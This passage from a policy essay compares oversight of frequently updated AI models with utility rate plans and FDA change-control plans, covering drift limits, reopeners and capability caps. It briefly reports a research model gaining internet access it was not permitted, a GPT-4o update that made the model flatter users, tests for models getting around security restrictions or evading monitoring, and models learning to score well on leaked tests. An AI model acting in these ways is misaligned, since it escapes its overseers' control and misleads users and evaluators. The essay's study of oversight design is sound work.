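
SB 53 also leaves "substantially modified" undefined. It requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. This approach has some merit, since a fixed legal test would soon be outdated and developers know their products best. However, it works only if developers write a test. OpenAI says its *Frontier Governance Framework* is the document California requires, but the framework does not define a substantial modification. The closest provision is its rule for updating Model Reports, which OpenAI applies to models subject to the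 EU's AI Act.

An earlier California law on disclosing training data also applies to substantial modifications, which it defines as updates that materially change what a system does or how well it performs, including through retraining. The legislature could have used this definition in SB 53. It would have been a broad test, probably covering many of the monthly changes to ChatGPT's everyday model. The California Department of Technology must review some of SB 53's definitions every year, including the one for a frontier developer, and can recommend changes.

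The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to review their safety protocols every year as their models' abilities changed. Governor Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law much more closely. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. To the extent that New York copies California's trigger, developers there will also decide for themselves which modifications are substantial.

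### OpenAI's reviews between stages

A developer can avoid some arguments about which updates are "material" by reviewing a model whenever it moves to a new setting. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described three stages for a model, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment. Staff must conduct a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before moving the model to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the announcement.

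During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model because it doesn't yet trust the model's behavior. Before employees can use the model for ordinary work, staff test whether it follows its developers' intentions and whether they can monitor it effectively. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of past work in Codex to measure how the model tends to behave. OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have. Once employees start using the model, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so the review comes just before a large increase in what the model could damage.

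Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and automated attacks on its safeguards, and publishes the results. It also sends its most capable models to outside testers. Staff re-examine warnings from the period of internal use, which makes it a kind of trial with measured results.

It is easier to tell whether a model has moved to a new group of users than whether its behavior has changed materially. But this trigger works best for new models. If OpenAI rewrites the system prompt of a model that is already public, the model stays at the same stage and the trigger doesn't apply, so the company would need another rule for deciding whether to review the change.

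The reviews are also internal. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its older safety policy, a Safety Advisory Group of staff makes recommendations, the company's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. There is some evidence that this committee uses its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested that models be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that has criticized OpenAI's restructuring. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework because it considered the original obsolete for models that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

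OpenAI wants to base some of these decisions on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by scoring its attempts. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it may be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

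Even an imperfect safety case might help classify updates, because the developer has to state what each conclusion depends on. Suppose the developer argues that a model won't help anyone make a biological weapon because it lacks the necessary knowledge. A new filter doesn't affect that argument, but further training on biology papers does. If the developer instead argues that a filter blocks the relevant requests, any change to the filter needs a test. OpenAI's guidelines concern training runs, so using safety cases this way for weekly updates would extend the guidelines.

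### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a similar timing problem with medical software. A manufacturer normally has to submit a new application before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The FDA aims to decide on the most common type of application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer to respond. A company that retrained its software every month could have three versions awaiting a decision at once.

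The FDA's answer was the predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits with its application for a device. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without applying again. The agency proposed the idea in 2019, Congress gave it a clear legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA finished its main guidance for AI software two years later.

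A plan has three parts. Imagine software that looks for bleeding in brain scans.

1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The manufacturer might propose to retrain the software on scans from more hospitals and make it work with two additional brands of scanner.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each change. It covers how staff will collect data and keep test scans out of the training data, how they will retrain the software, which results count as a pass, and how they will deliver the update and inform users. The manufacturer might promise that a new version will find at least 92% of bleeds and wrongly flag no more than 10% of healthy scans, on every brand of scanner.
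3. The impact assessment sets out the expected benefits and risks. It compares the device after each change with the device before any changes, and considers how the changes affect one another and what happens if the manufacturer makes all of them.

If the retrained software finds 94% of bleeds and passes the other tests, the manufacturer records the results and releases it. If it finds only 90%, the manufacturer can't release that version under the plan. If the manufacturer wants the software to look for tumors too, it needs a new application, because the device would have a different purpose. The manufacturer also generally needs the FDA's agreement to change the plan, so it can't lower the pass mark on its own after a bad result.

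In 2020 the FDA authorized Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, and highlighted the manufacturer's plan for future changes. It has since authorized plans for a variety of other AI devices. There is much less public evidence on how manufacturers use these plans, or on whether patients fare as well as they would under repeated applications. This is partly because the FDA publishes its decisions on applications, and a change that follows the plan doesn't need a new application.

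Like performance-based regulation, the plan is a bargain. The EU's Code already contains some parts of such a plan (Samwald et al.). In the Model Report, a developer must describe the techniques it intends to use on the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ in their abilities and tendencies. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its safety justification would stop holding. However, the Code does not provide for agreeing on tests in advance or allow a developer to skip assessing a material change that passes them.

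Writing a plan for a general-purpose model would be harder than writing one for the brain-scan software. The software has one purpose, a known kind of input and an answer that doctors can check. If it finds bleeds accurately on a good sample of scans, it's probably fit for that purpose. People use a chatbot for homework, legal advice, programming and companionship, and many of those conversations have no single right answer. Some users also try to make the chatbot produce responses it shouldn't, whereas brain scans aren't designed to trick the software.

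The effects of a change are also harder to confine in a chatbot than in scan software, because a chatbot handles many unrelated tasks. Further training can unintentionally change its behavior, as happened with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. That update would have been approved under a plan with pass marks for mathematics, coding and dangerous requests.

A developer could probably still write plans for some parts of its product. A filter for requests about biological weapons is quite like a medical device, because it takes in text and either blocks it or doesn't, and experts can label test examples. Three entries in an invented plan for a chatbot might look like this.

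| Planned change | Test of each new version | Release without a new review if |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the biological-weapons filter | 5,000 requests that experts have labeled as harmful or harmless | The filter blocks at least 98% of the harmful requests and at most 2% of the harmless ones |
| Raise thinking time to no more than twice the reviewed level | Tests of dangerous abilities at the new level | Scores stay within an agreed margin of the reviewed version's |
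| Adjust tone through further training | Tests of refusals, flattery and replies to people in distress, plus long conversations with expert testers | Every score stays within its limit and no tester has an unresolved concern |

The filter entry is fairly convincing. The entry on tone is the weakest, because its value depends on whether someone thought of the right tests. It includes the testers' judgment because only the testers noticed anything odd about GPT-4o during OpenAI's process.

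### Small changes that add up

Suppose a developer tests every version of a chatbot on 10,000 randomly chosen conversations. The original version gives a harmful response in 100 of them. Each weekly update then raises that number by 2%, so after n updates it is 100 × 1.02ⁿ.

| Updates since the start | Harmful responses per 10,000 | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the last six-monthly review | Compared with the original |
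|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | +2% | +2% | +2% |
| 10 | 122 | +2% | +22% | +22% |
| 26 | 167 | +2% | +67% | +67% |
| 36 | 204 | +2% | +22% | +104% |
| 52 | 280 | +2% | +67% | +180% |

After a year the rate is 2.8 times as high as at the start, although no update looked alarming. A developer who compared each version only with the one before would probably miss the 2% rise each week. The count for an unchanged model would typically vary by about 10 from one test to the next, so a rise from 100 to 102 could easily be chance. Detecting a 2% rise with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real change would take almost 4 million conversations with each version, but about 900 would be enough to detect the whole year's change by the same standard.

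The figures for the six-monthly review also show that reviewers can miss a large cumulative change if they compare each model only with the last version they reviewed. Suppose they call a change material if the rate has doubled since their last review. They find a rise of 67% in June and another 67% in December, and approve the model both times. If the rate keeps rising at this pace, after two years it will be almost eight times the original, and the model will have passed every review. To detect the cumulative change, reviewers need to make at least some comparisons with a fixed earlier version.

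Under the EU's exemption for unchanged models, if a developer decides that it needn't update its Model Report, the old report remains the point of comparison, so later comparisons include every change since that report. The comparison may start again from the new version if the developer files an update. Conscientious reporting could therefore make slow deterioration harder to see, unless each report also gives results for the original model.

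Comparing with the original isn't sufficient either. Suppose earlier updates cut harmful responses from 100 to 60, and then one bad update raises them to 110. The model is only 10% worse than the original, which might be within the limit, but 83% worse than it was before the update. Comparing it with the previous version reveals the sudden fault and shows staff which update to undo. A supervisor would want both comparisons because they catch different failures.

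A fixed baseline takes some upkeep. If the developer uses the same test questions for years, the questions may leak into training data, and the model may learn to do well on them without becoming safer. The developer can write new questions, but then it can't compare the new scores with the old ones. The best solution is probably to keep a copy of the baseline model and run it on the new questions too. This takes much less compute than training a model, though a supervisor would have to make sure the developer doesn't delete the copy when it retires the model from public use.

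### Limits on total drift

A drift limit sets how far a measure can move from the fixed baseline, over all updates together, before the model needs another full review. With a limit of 20% in the example above, the tenth update would trigger a review, since the total increase is about 19.5% after nine updates and 21.9% after ten. The developer would no longer have to argue about whether that update was material by itself, and splitting a large change into several small ones wouldn't avoid a review.

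A price cap similarly prevents a utility from gaining extra revenue by dividing one large price increase into many small ones. But changes in safety are harder to add up than changes in price.

Larger tests make it easier to tell a real change from chance. In a test of 10,000 conversations, a rise from 100 harmful responses to 122 could still be luck. In a test of 100,000, a similar rise, from 1,000 to 1,219, would be far more than chance would explain. Tracking more measures also makes false alarms more likely. If a developer tracks 50 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, for every update. Stricter limits reduce false alarms but miss more real changes. A sensible developer would repeat any suspicious test on fresh conversations before calling in the reviewers.

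Averages can also hide serious changes. If conversations with people in a mental-health crisis produce 1% of all harmful responses, a tripling of the rate in those conversations raises the overall count by only 2%, which would look the same as one harmless week in the table. The most serious kinds of harm therefore need their own limits and, because they are rare, larger samples or deliberately difficult test conversations.

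Limits on drift can't catch changes in behavior that nobody measures. One backstop is to also track simpler quantities, such as the number of updates, the months since the last full review or the amount of additional training. SB 53 already counts the computing power used for later training toward the total that determines whether a model is large enough to be covered. A similar rule could require a full review after a certain amount of retraining, even if every score looked good.

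### Automated checks

Testing every update against two older versions would take people a lot of work. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced more automated evaluations in April 2025 to keep up with model improvements, which the company could now make more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, go further and expect AI systems to take over many compliance tasks, including running evaluations, writing transparency reports, watching for incidents and notifying regulators. They generally disagree about how strictly governments should regulate AI, but both think automation could reduce the conflict between safety and the cost of compliance.

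Their most original proposal is the "automatability trigger", which would let a legislature pass a rule now but have it take effect only once AI tools have brought the cost of compliance below a set level. For example, a law could require a developer to compare every update with a fixed baseline as soon as the comparison costs less than $10,000. This would especially help small companies, since large ones can more easily afford compliance staff. However, the rule might take effect only after the harm it was meant to prevent. Someone would also have to decide when the cost has fallen far enough, and developers would have a reason to report high costs.

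O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that proper use of such tools could count as evidence of compliance. This seems reasonable for paperwork and tests with clear answers, but it is riskier for judging whether an update is safe. If a developer uses one of its own models to examine the next one, both may miss the same problems, and a favorable automated report would then provide less assurance than it appears to.

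Automation would probably have helped with the GPT-5.2 error, because a program can easily check every day whether Extended thinking is as long as it was the day before. Merely running OpenAI's existing tests faster would have helped less with GPT-4o. A more open-ended check might have worked better. An AI reviewer could read thousands of pairs of answers from the old and new versions and describe how they differ, even if nobody had thought to test for flattery. A person would still need to decide whether a difference is a fault, since developers make most updates to change something.

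O'Keefe and Frazier argue that automated compliance works best if regulators automate some of their own work too. If ten developers each file a report with every weekly update, their supervisor receives 520 reports a year. If its staff can read only 50, the other 470 can be consulted after something has gone wrong but offer little protection before then.

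## Fixed terms, periodic resets and early reopening

A review trigger applies to one update at a time. A supervisor must also decide how long the wider terms, including the baseline and the limits on drift, should last and what would justify changing them early. Many utility regulators have settled on terms of four or five years, which is reasonable for a business that owns poles and cables but far too long for frontier AI. The utility record still helps supervisors choose a shorter term.

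### From one reset to the next

A multi-year rate plan starts with an ordinary rate case, which sets the company's revenue for the first year. The regulator then holds no rate case until the reset. Lowry, Makos and colleagues (2017) found that rate cases under these plans usually come four or five years apart, though many states have also tried plans of only two years. Their study, *State Performance-Based Regulation Using Multiyear Rate Plans for U.S. Electric Utilities*, was done for Berkeley Lab, an American government laboratory.

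Between rate cases, a formula adjusts the company's revenue. A common version is:

R(t) = R(t−1) × (1 + I − X) + Z

R(t) is the revenue the company may collect in year t. I is inflation, taken from a published index. X is the productivity offset, the yearly improvement the regulator expects from a reasonably efficient company. Regulators often base X on the record of the whole industry and may add a little to make the target more demanding. Z covers costs outside the company's control, such as repairing damage from a severe storm or burying power lines to comply with a new law. Apart from Z, nothing in the yearly adjustment depends on the company's own spending.

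The invented company in the rate-case example has a revenue requirement of $690 million. If inflation is 3%, X is 1% and a storm causes $5 million of damage, the company may collect 690 × 1.02 + 5, or $708.8 million. If its costs for the year, including the storm and the allowed return, are $704 million, it keeps the remaining $4.8 million. If they are $715 million, its shareholders lose $6.2 million. The regulator leaves the storm money out of the following year's starting figure so that customers don't pay for the same storm every year.

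Many plans also pass some costs through to customers, mainly fuel and purchased power. This gives the company less reason to economize on them, but neither side has to gamble on the price of gas.

With the same inflation and no more storms, the company's allowed revenue would reach about $762 million after five years. If its costs grew by only 1% a year, they would reach about $725 million. At the reset, the regulator examines those costs and sets the next plan's starting revenue close to them. From then on, customers receive the $37 million a year that the company had been keeping.

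### Why the length of the term matters

Suppose the company finds a permanent saving on the first day of a plan. At a discount rate of 8%, each year's saving is worth 1/1.08 as much as the previous year's. A company that keeps the saving for n years therefore keeps this share of its total value:

1 − 1.08^(−n)

The company keeps about 7% of the benefit under a one-year term, 32% under a five-year term and 46% under an eight-year term, and customers receive the rest. A manager might well be willing to close a depot or argue with a supplier if the company keeps 32%, but perhaps not if it keeps only 7%.

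A longer term also prolongs the effect of the regulator's mistakes. If the starting revenue in the example is 2% too high, customers overpay by $13.8 million a year. In today's money, the error costs them about $55 million over a five-year term and $79 million over an eight-year term.

Lowry and colleagues looked for the effect of plan length in two ways. They built a numerical model of utilities with different amounts of waste and used it to compare how strongly various regulatory systems would encourage savings. They also compared the productivity of real utilities with the national norm. Companies that went many years without a rate case improved significantly faster than the norm. Between 1974 and 1985, when rate cases were frequent, the utility sector's productivity fell further behind the wider economy's than it had in the early postwar years. Lowry and colleagues concluded that cost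 savings of 3% to 10% after ten years appear achievable, which would be roughly $21 million to $69 million a year for the invented company.

These savings are plausible but not certain. Oil shocks and high inflation also occurred between 1974 and 1985. A company whose costs are already under control has less need for a rate case, so good performance may partly explain the long gaps between cases. Lowry also runs a consultancy that has advised and testified on such plans since the 1990s.

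The case studies are more varied than the averages. In Iowa, MidAmerican Energy's prices stayed frozen from 1997 to 2013, even for the energy it supplied. Central Maine Power used the pricing freedom in its plans to sign special contracts with large customers, who kept contributing to the network's fixed costs. Ontario has put dozens of local power distributors on multi-year plans, and found it difficult to design them for surges in capital spending. A formula that raises revenue by a couple of percent a year suits a company whose spending changes steadily, but not one that suddenly has to rebuild half its network. AI development is at least as uneven as the distributors' capital spending.

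### Ratchets and savings held back

A company that does well under one plan can expect a harder target in the next. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and the classic examples come from Soviet factories, whose managers avoided beating the plan by much because planners would then raise the quota. British Telecom's price caps also tightened. The first, in 1984, held price increases to 3 percentage points below inflation, and the gap widened to 4.5 points in 1989, 6.25 in 1991 and 7.5 in 1993. This was partly because the regulator learned what BT could manage, and customers benefited. But a company that sees the pattern has a reason to look less efficient than it is.

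The ratchet is strongest just before a reset. Suppose the invented company could make a permanent saving of $20 million a year at the start of the last year of a five-year plan. If it acts at once, it keeps the saving for one year, worth $18.5 million after discounting. If it waits until the new plan begins, it keeps the saving for five years, worth about $74 million on the same basis. That $74 million would otherwise have gone to customers, and nobody gets the $18.5 million from the final year. For similar reasons, a company may put off repairs early in a plan and do them in the year that the regulator will use to set the next plan's revenue.

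Regulators can reduce this problem with an efficiency carryover mechanism, which lets the company keep a share of its lasting gains for a set time after the plan ends. If the invented company could keep each saving for five years, no matter when it made the saving, acting at once would be worth $80 million and waiting would still be worth $74 million, so the company would have no reason to wait. Regulators can also base each company's target on the results of the others. With 60 distributors, one company's result makes up only a sixtieth of the average. This would work less well for frontier AI, where a few developers would each have a large effect on the average and could easily guess how the others were doing.

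An AI supervisor would face a ratchet too. Suppose a developer's limit is 100 harmful responses per 10,000 conversations, and the developer could reach 60 with some effort. If it expects 60 to become its next limit, it may prefer to stop at 90. The supervisor can't promise never to tighten the limit, because users should benefit from safer methods. But it could announce the tightening in advance, much as a regulator announces X, so that a developer's own results affect its next limit less.

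### Reopening a plan early

Some American plans contain an "off-ramp", a reopener that lets the regulator or the company ask for a review under conditions stated at the start. The usual condition is an extremely high or low return for shareholders. With an allowed return of 10%, for example, a plan might permit a review if the actual return fell below 6% or rose above 14%. Under other plans, the company shares unusual profits or losses with customers according to a formula, which often ignores small deviations from the allowed return. This sharing can make a full reopening unnecessary.

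The condition for early reopening needs to be set carefully because it changes behavior before anyone invokes it. A company earning 13.9% under that off-ramp has little reason to look for further savings. If the condition is too easy to meet, the plan becomes a series of rate cases again, and if it is too hard, a bad forecast stays in force until the reset.

No stated condition triggered Britain's best-known early reopening. In August 1994 Littlechild, by then the electricity regulator, announced new caps for local distribution companies. Soon afterwards one of them, Northern Electric, tried to fend off a takeover by promising its shareholders more than £500 million, which suggested that the new caps were far too loose. In March 1995, weeks before the caps were due to begin, Littlechild announced that he would review them. Thirteen months later, in April 1996, the companies had to cut their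 prices by a further 10% to 13%. Customers benefited, but the companies also learned that it was unwise to show off their financial strength.

British regulators have since changed their minds about term length too. The first limits on water prices, in 1989, were meant to last ten years, but the regulator used an option to reset them after five. Electricity distribution mostly had five-year plans until the energy regulator, Ofgem, adopted a system called RIIO, with eight-year terms to encourage companies to think further ahead. The eight-year plan for local electricity networks ran from 2015 to 2023. Well before it ended, Ofgem had decided to return to five years, because companies were earning more than it had expected and the networks' needs were hard to forecast that far ahead. Since eight years was too long for electricity networks, the longest suitable term for AI models is probably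 much shorter.

### What a term would mean at AI's pace

A multi-year plan makes full reviews less frequent, which seems a poor fit for a product that changes every week. It is safe only if metrics and reopeners catch serious problems between reviews. Electricity regulators can rely on them to some extent because customers notice power cuts. AI metrics are less dependable, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o showed.

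New models also become much more capable within any normal utility term. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) over m months. The table shows that growth alongside the share of a permanent saving that a utility would keep over the same term.

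| Length of term | Share of a saving the utility keeps | Growth in AI time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 4% | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 7% | 10 times |
| 2 years | 14% | about 100 times |
| 5 years | 32% | about 100,000 times |

The last figure extends the current pace and isn't a forecast. The best public models now handle tasks that take a person about 27 hours, so five more years at this pace would bring that to about 1,400 working years. No regulator could write sensible terms for that. Even the one-year figure is a problem because safety arguments often depend on what a model can't do, although a model that handles tasks ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as dangerous. If a developer argues that its models are safe because they usually fail at a cyberattack that would take an expert a full working week, and the models start at 27 hours, the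 argument would hold for about two months.

The table also shows that only part of the utility bargain would work for AI. A five-year term gives a company a strong incentive because the company keeps so much of what it saves. A term short enough for AI would give almost no incentive, even if safety could be measured perfectly. Fixed terms could still make an AI supervisor's work more predictable, but the incentive to perform well would have to come from something else, such as payments or penalties.

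It might be better to define the term by progress as well as by date, just as car makers recommend a service every 10,000 miles or every year, whichever comes first. If each doubling of the time horizon required a full review, one would be due every 3.6 months at the current pace, or about three a year, which leaves ample time for a six-week review. If the doubling time fell below six weeks, reviewers could not keep up unless the developer slowed down or they found a faster method.

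This kind of term would have been useful in 2026, when the pace of progress changed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its models predict text. The error had been falling by about 0.022 a year since 2022, but from February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. If developers had agreed in January to a limit that allowed one year of progress at the old rate, OpenAI would have used up that allowance in about seven weeks at the new rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a smaller change at Anthropic, where METR estimates that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR's plausible range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. The two results measure different things, but after either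 change, a plan based on the earlier trend would have been out of date.

A supervisor could reset the numerical limits every few months. The developer's duty to give access, the definitions of incidents and the procedure for setting limits could stay fixed for several years. Developers would then know how the supervisor will make decisions, even if nobody can yet know what the limits should be in two years.

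### Limits that rise in steps

A few proposals would apply a similar idea to AI development itself, with a temporary limit on how capable new models may be. In *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, the limit follows a calendar:

- Before training: each company registers a plan that describes how it expects the model to behave and what would make it stop.
- January 1: the regulator raises the maximum size of a training run.
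- June 30: the regulator treats all models submitted by this date as if they had arrived together.
- July to December: the regulator tests them, and rival companies may get limited access to demonstrate faults.
- December 31: the regulator approves the models that pass, and safety researchers can study them for the next year.

If no model of the new size passes, the next increase waits until one does. Models two or three generations old need no approval. Because all companies share the same deadline, none gains by rushing to finish training in February, which removes one reason to cut corners. The rule for failure is also better than its utility equivalent, because developers can go on selling last year's models until somebody builds a safe larger one, whereas a power company has to charge something after a reset.

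The calendar looks slow compared with METR's figures, however. Time horizons could triple while the regulator tests a model and grow tenfold between one January and the next. The plan assumes that tests designed for one generation of models will work for the next, which becomes less plausible as the steps between them get larger. The yearly steps might slow progress, though developers could still improve a model through later training or more thinking time. *Rolling Thresholds* lists this as an open problem and doesn't settle whether the regulator should also approve such changes. The plan would put few restrictions on the use of approved models, so as it stands it does little about weekly updates.

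OpenAI's version depends on a milestone rather than a schedule. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and agree not to go below a certain level until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so a lower number is better. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, known as loss.

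Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they didn't propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. Downes (2026), in a brief commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, considers the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh for a starting proposal, but a limit with no set level wouldn't constrain developers, just as a price cap with no price wouldn't constrain a power company.

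Perplexity does have an advantage over the size of a training run. Developers keep finding ways to train a better model with the same computing power. A METR commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observed that perplexity captures much of that progress, whereas a limit on computing power misses it. Perplexity has also remained useful while models have outgrown many benchmarks, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

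Its main weakness is that it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve with the reply. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives Kaplan's comparison of loss with a general index of capability.

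| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Much of the difference in capability comes from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan also objects that a developer could shift its score by changing how it trains or tests a model, and that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Companies' scores also aren't directly comparable, because each company uses its own code as the test text.

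The same weakness makes perplexity nearly useless for judging updates to a deployed model. OpenAI could have trained GPT-4o to flatter its users without changing the pretraining score. At best, perplexity could help decide when a new generation of models requires new terms, and the drift limits would still have to cover the updates in between.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, support the idea despite further problems. In their simplest example of gaming, a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity on ordinary text. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. They think a third party could fairly easily build a common test set, and they also want a third party to settle disputes, since Pachocki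 named no one to do it.

Larsen and colleagues also worry that a capped developer would keep discovering better training methods and save them up, so that capabilities could jump when the limit rose or if the developer broke it. This closely resembles a utility delaying a saving until its new plan begins, which costs customers some money. A sudden jump in AI capabilities would be worse, because it would come just after a reset, when the supervisor's new limits and tests had barely been tried. Raising the limit gradually would help. They would also limit research into more efficient training, which seems much harder to enforce than a limit on finished models. They still argue that the time gained is usually worth having, and that an imperfect standard can improve once it exists.

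Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic has begun to publish figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covering how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Several measures are harder to game than one, but they leave more room for argument about whether a developer has crossed the limit. The developers would therefore need to agree beforehand on what happens when the measures give conflicting results.

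If AI developers judge for themselves whether they have reached the safety milestone, they control the timing, which gives them the same advantage as a utility that chooses when to file a rate case. A fixed date avoids this but may come too early or too late. *Rolling Thresholds* combines a date with a test that someone other than the developer marks, and that combination is probably worth keeping even if a year is the wrong interval.

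### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The closest AI has come to a reopener was voluntary. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. On September 20, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed on October 1, and its frontier training now has no live internet access.

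The September pause resembled a reopener in that an unexpected event interrupted the work and led to new terms. It took 11 days, while Littlechild needed 13 months. But OpenAI alone decided whether the event was serious enough to stop work, what had to change and when it was safe to continue. Another company could have kept working after the same event.

Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and they use this to argue for shared rules. Outsiders can't easily check how much the pause hurt OpenAI's position. At METR's pace, a developer that made no progress for 11 days would fall about 7% behind the trend in time horizons, and OpenAI presumably made some progress, since it paused only part of its work. But repeated pauses would add up, and an AI developer, unlike a local power company, might lose customers to a rival while the regulator reopens its plan.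 A reopener that applied to every developer would therefore be fairer than one that relied on the most cautious company to stop first.

It would also need a fallback that takes effect immediately. When a utility regulator reopens a plan, the old prices usually stay in place until the new ones are ready, and at worst somebody overpays for a year. With AI, keeping the old terms could leave a faulty model in use. A hypothetical set of reopeners might look like this.

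| Event | Immediate fallback | Terms to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a computer system it had no permission to use | Suspend the training run or the tool involved | Containment and internet access |
| A capability measure has doubled since the last full review | Release no more capable model | Limits and required safeguards |
| A deployed model exceeds a drift limit for a serious harm | Return to the last version within the limit | Tests and limits for that harm |

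Each event reopens only the terms it affects, so a developer with one bad result doesn't have to renegotiate everything. The third fallback is the easiest to carry out. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day. The second would be the hardest to enforce, because a developer with a finished model it couldn't sell would have a strong incentive to argue that the measure had risen by only 90%.

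## Choosing and measuring outcomes

Drift limits and reopeners are useful only if someone measures the right thing in the same way every time. Electricity regulators have an unusually good measure, the number of minutes a year the average customer spends without power. AI has no measure as good yet, though developers have published some figures that could contribute to one.

### Minutes without power

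The measure is called SAIDI, the System Average Interruption Duration Index. For any day or year:

SAIDI = sum of (minutes each interruption lasted × customers affected) ÷ customers served

The engineering association IEEE (2004), which defines the index in its guide, gives the example of a company with 2,000 customers. One evening in March 1994, 200 of them lost power for 20 minutes, 400 for one minute and 700 for 513.5 minutes. The one-minute interruption is too short to count, so the index for that day is (20 × 200 + 513.5 × 700) ÷ 2,000, or 181.73 minutes. The longest interruption ended the next morning, but all of it counts toward the day it began.

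Calculating SAIDI takes little judgment, because a house either has power or doesn't, but companies still have to agree on how long an outage must last to count. According to Electricity Canada's *System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI)*, IEEE treats an interruption of up to five minutes as momentary, while Canadian utilities set the limit at one minute and some European countries at three. A company with many four-minute interruptions would therefore look better under the IEEE rule than under the Canadian one.

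Storms are a bigger problem because they can make the total time customers spend without power reflect the weather more than the company's performance. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025) reports that American customers went without power for an average of 11 hours in 2024, and that major events such as hurricanes caused nearly nine of those hours. Other interruptions total about two hours in a typical year.

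IEEE's guide separates the worst days from the rest as follows:

1. Collect the company's SAIDI for every day of the past five years, leaving out days with no interruptions.
2. Take the natural logarithm of each value, so that a few enormous days don't swamp the others.
3. Find the average of the logarithms, α, and their standard deviation, β.
4. Calculate the threshold e^(α + 2.5β).
5. Over the next year, treat any day above the threshold as a "major event day" and report it separately.

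Suppose α is −1.2 and β is 1.3. The average customer then loses about 0.3 minutes of service on a typical day, and the threshold is about 7.8 minutes. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, about two days a year will exceed it.

The method identifies major events by their size, regardless of cause, so a blackout the company caused can count as one. A bad grid can still look bad when these days are left out. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Duration of power outages in Puerto Rico not caused by major events* (2026) reports that customers there lost 36 hours of power in 2025 excluding major events, and another 23 hours because of them.

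For AI, the main figure should include the worst days. If a way around a chatbot's safeguards spreads online one evening, that evening probably matters more than the rest of the month. But the practice of reporting extreme days separately is still worth copying, because otherwise one bad evening could hide a slow decline in the ordinary figures, or the decline could hide the bad evening.

### Choosing a baseline

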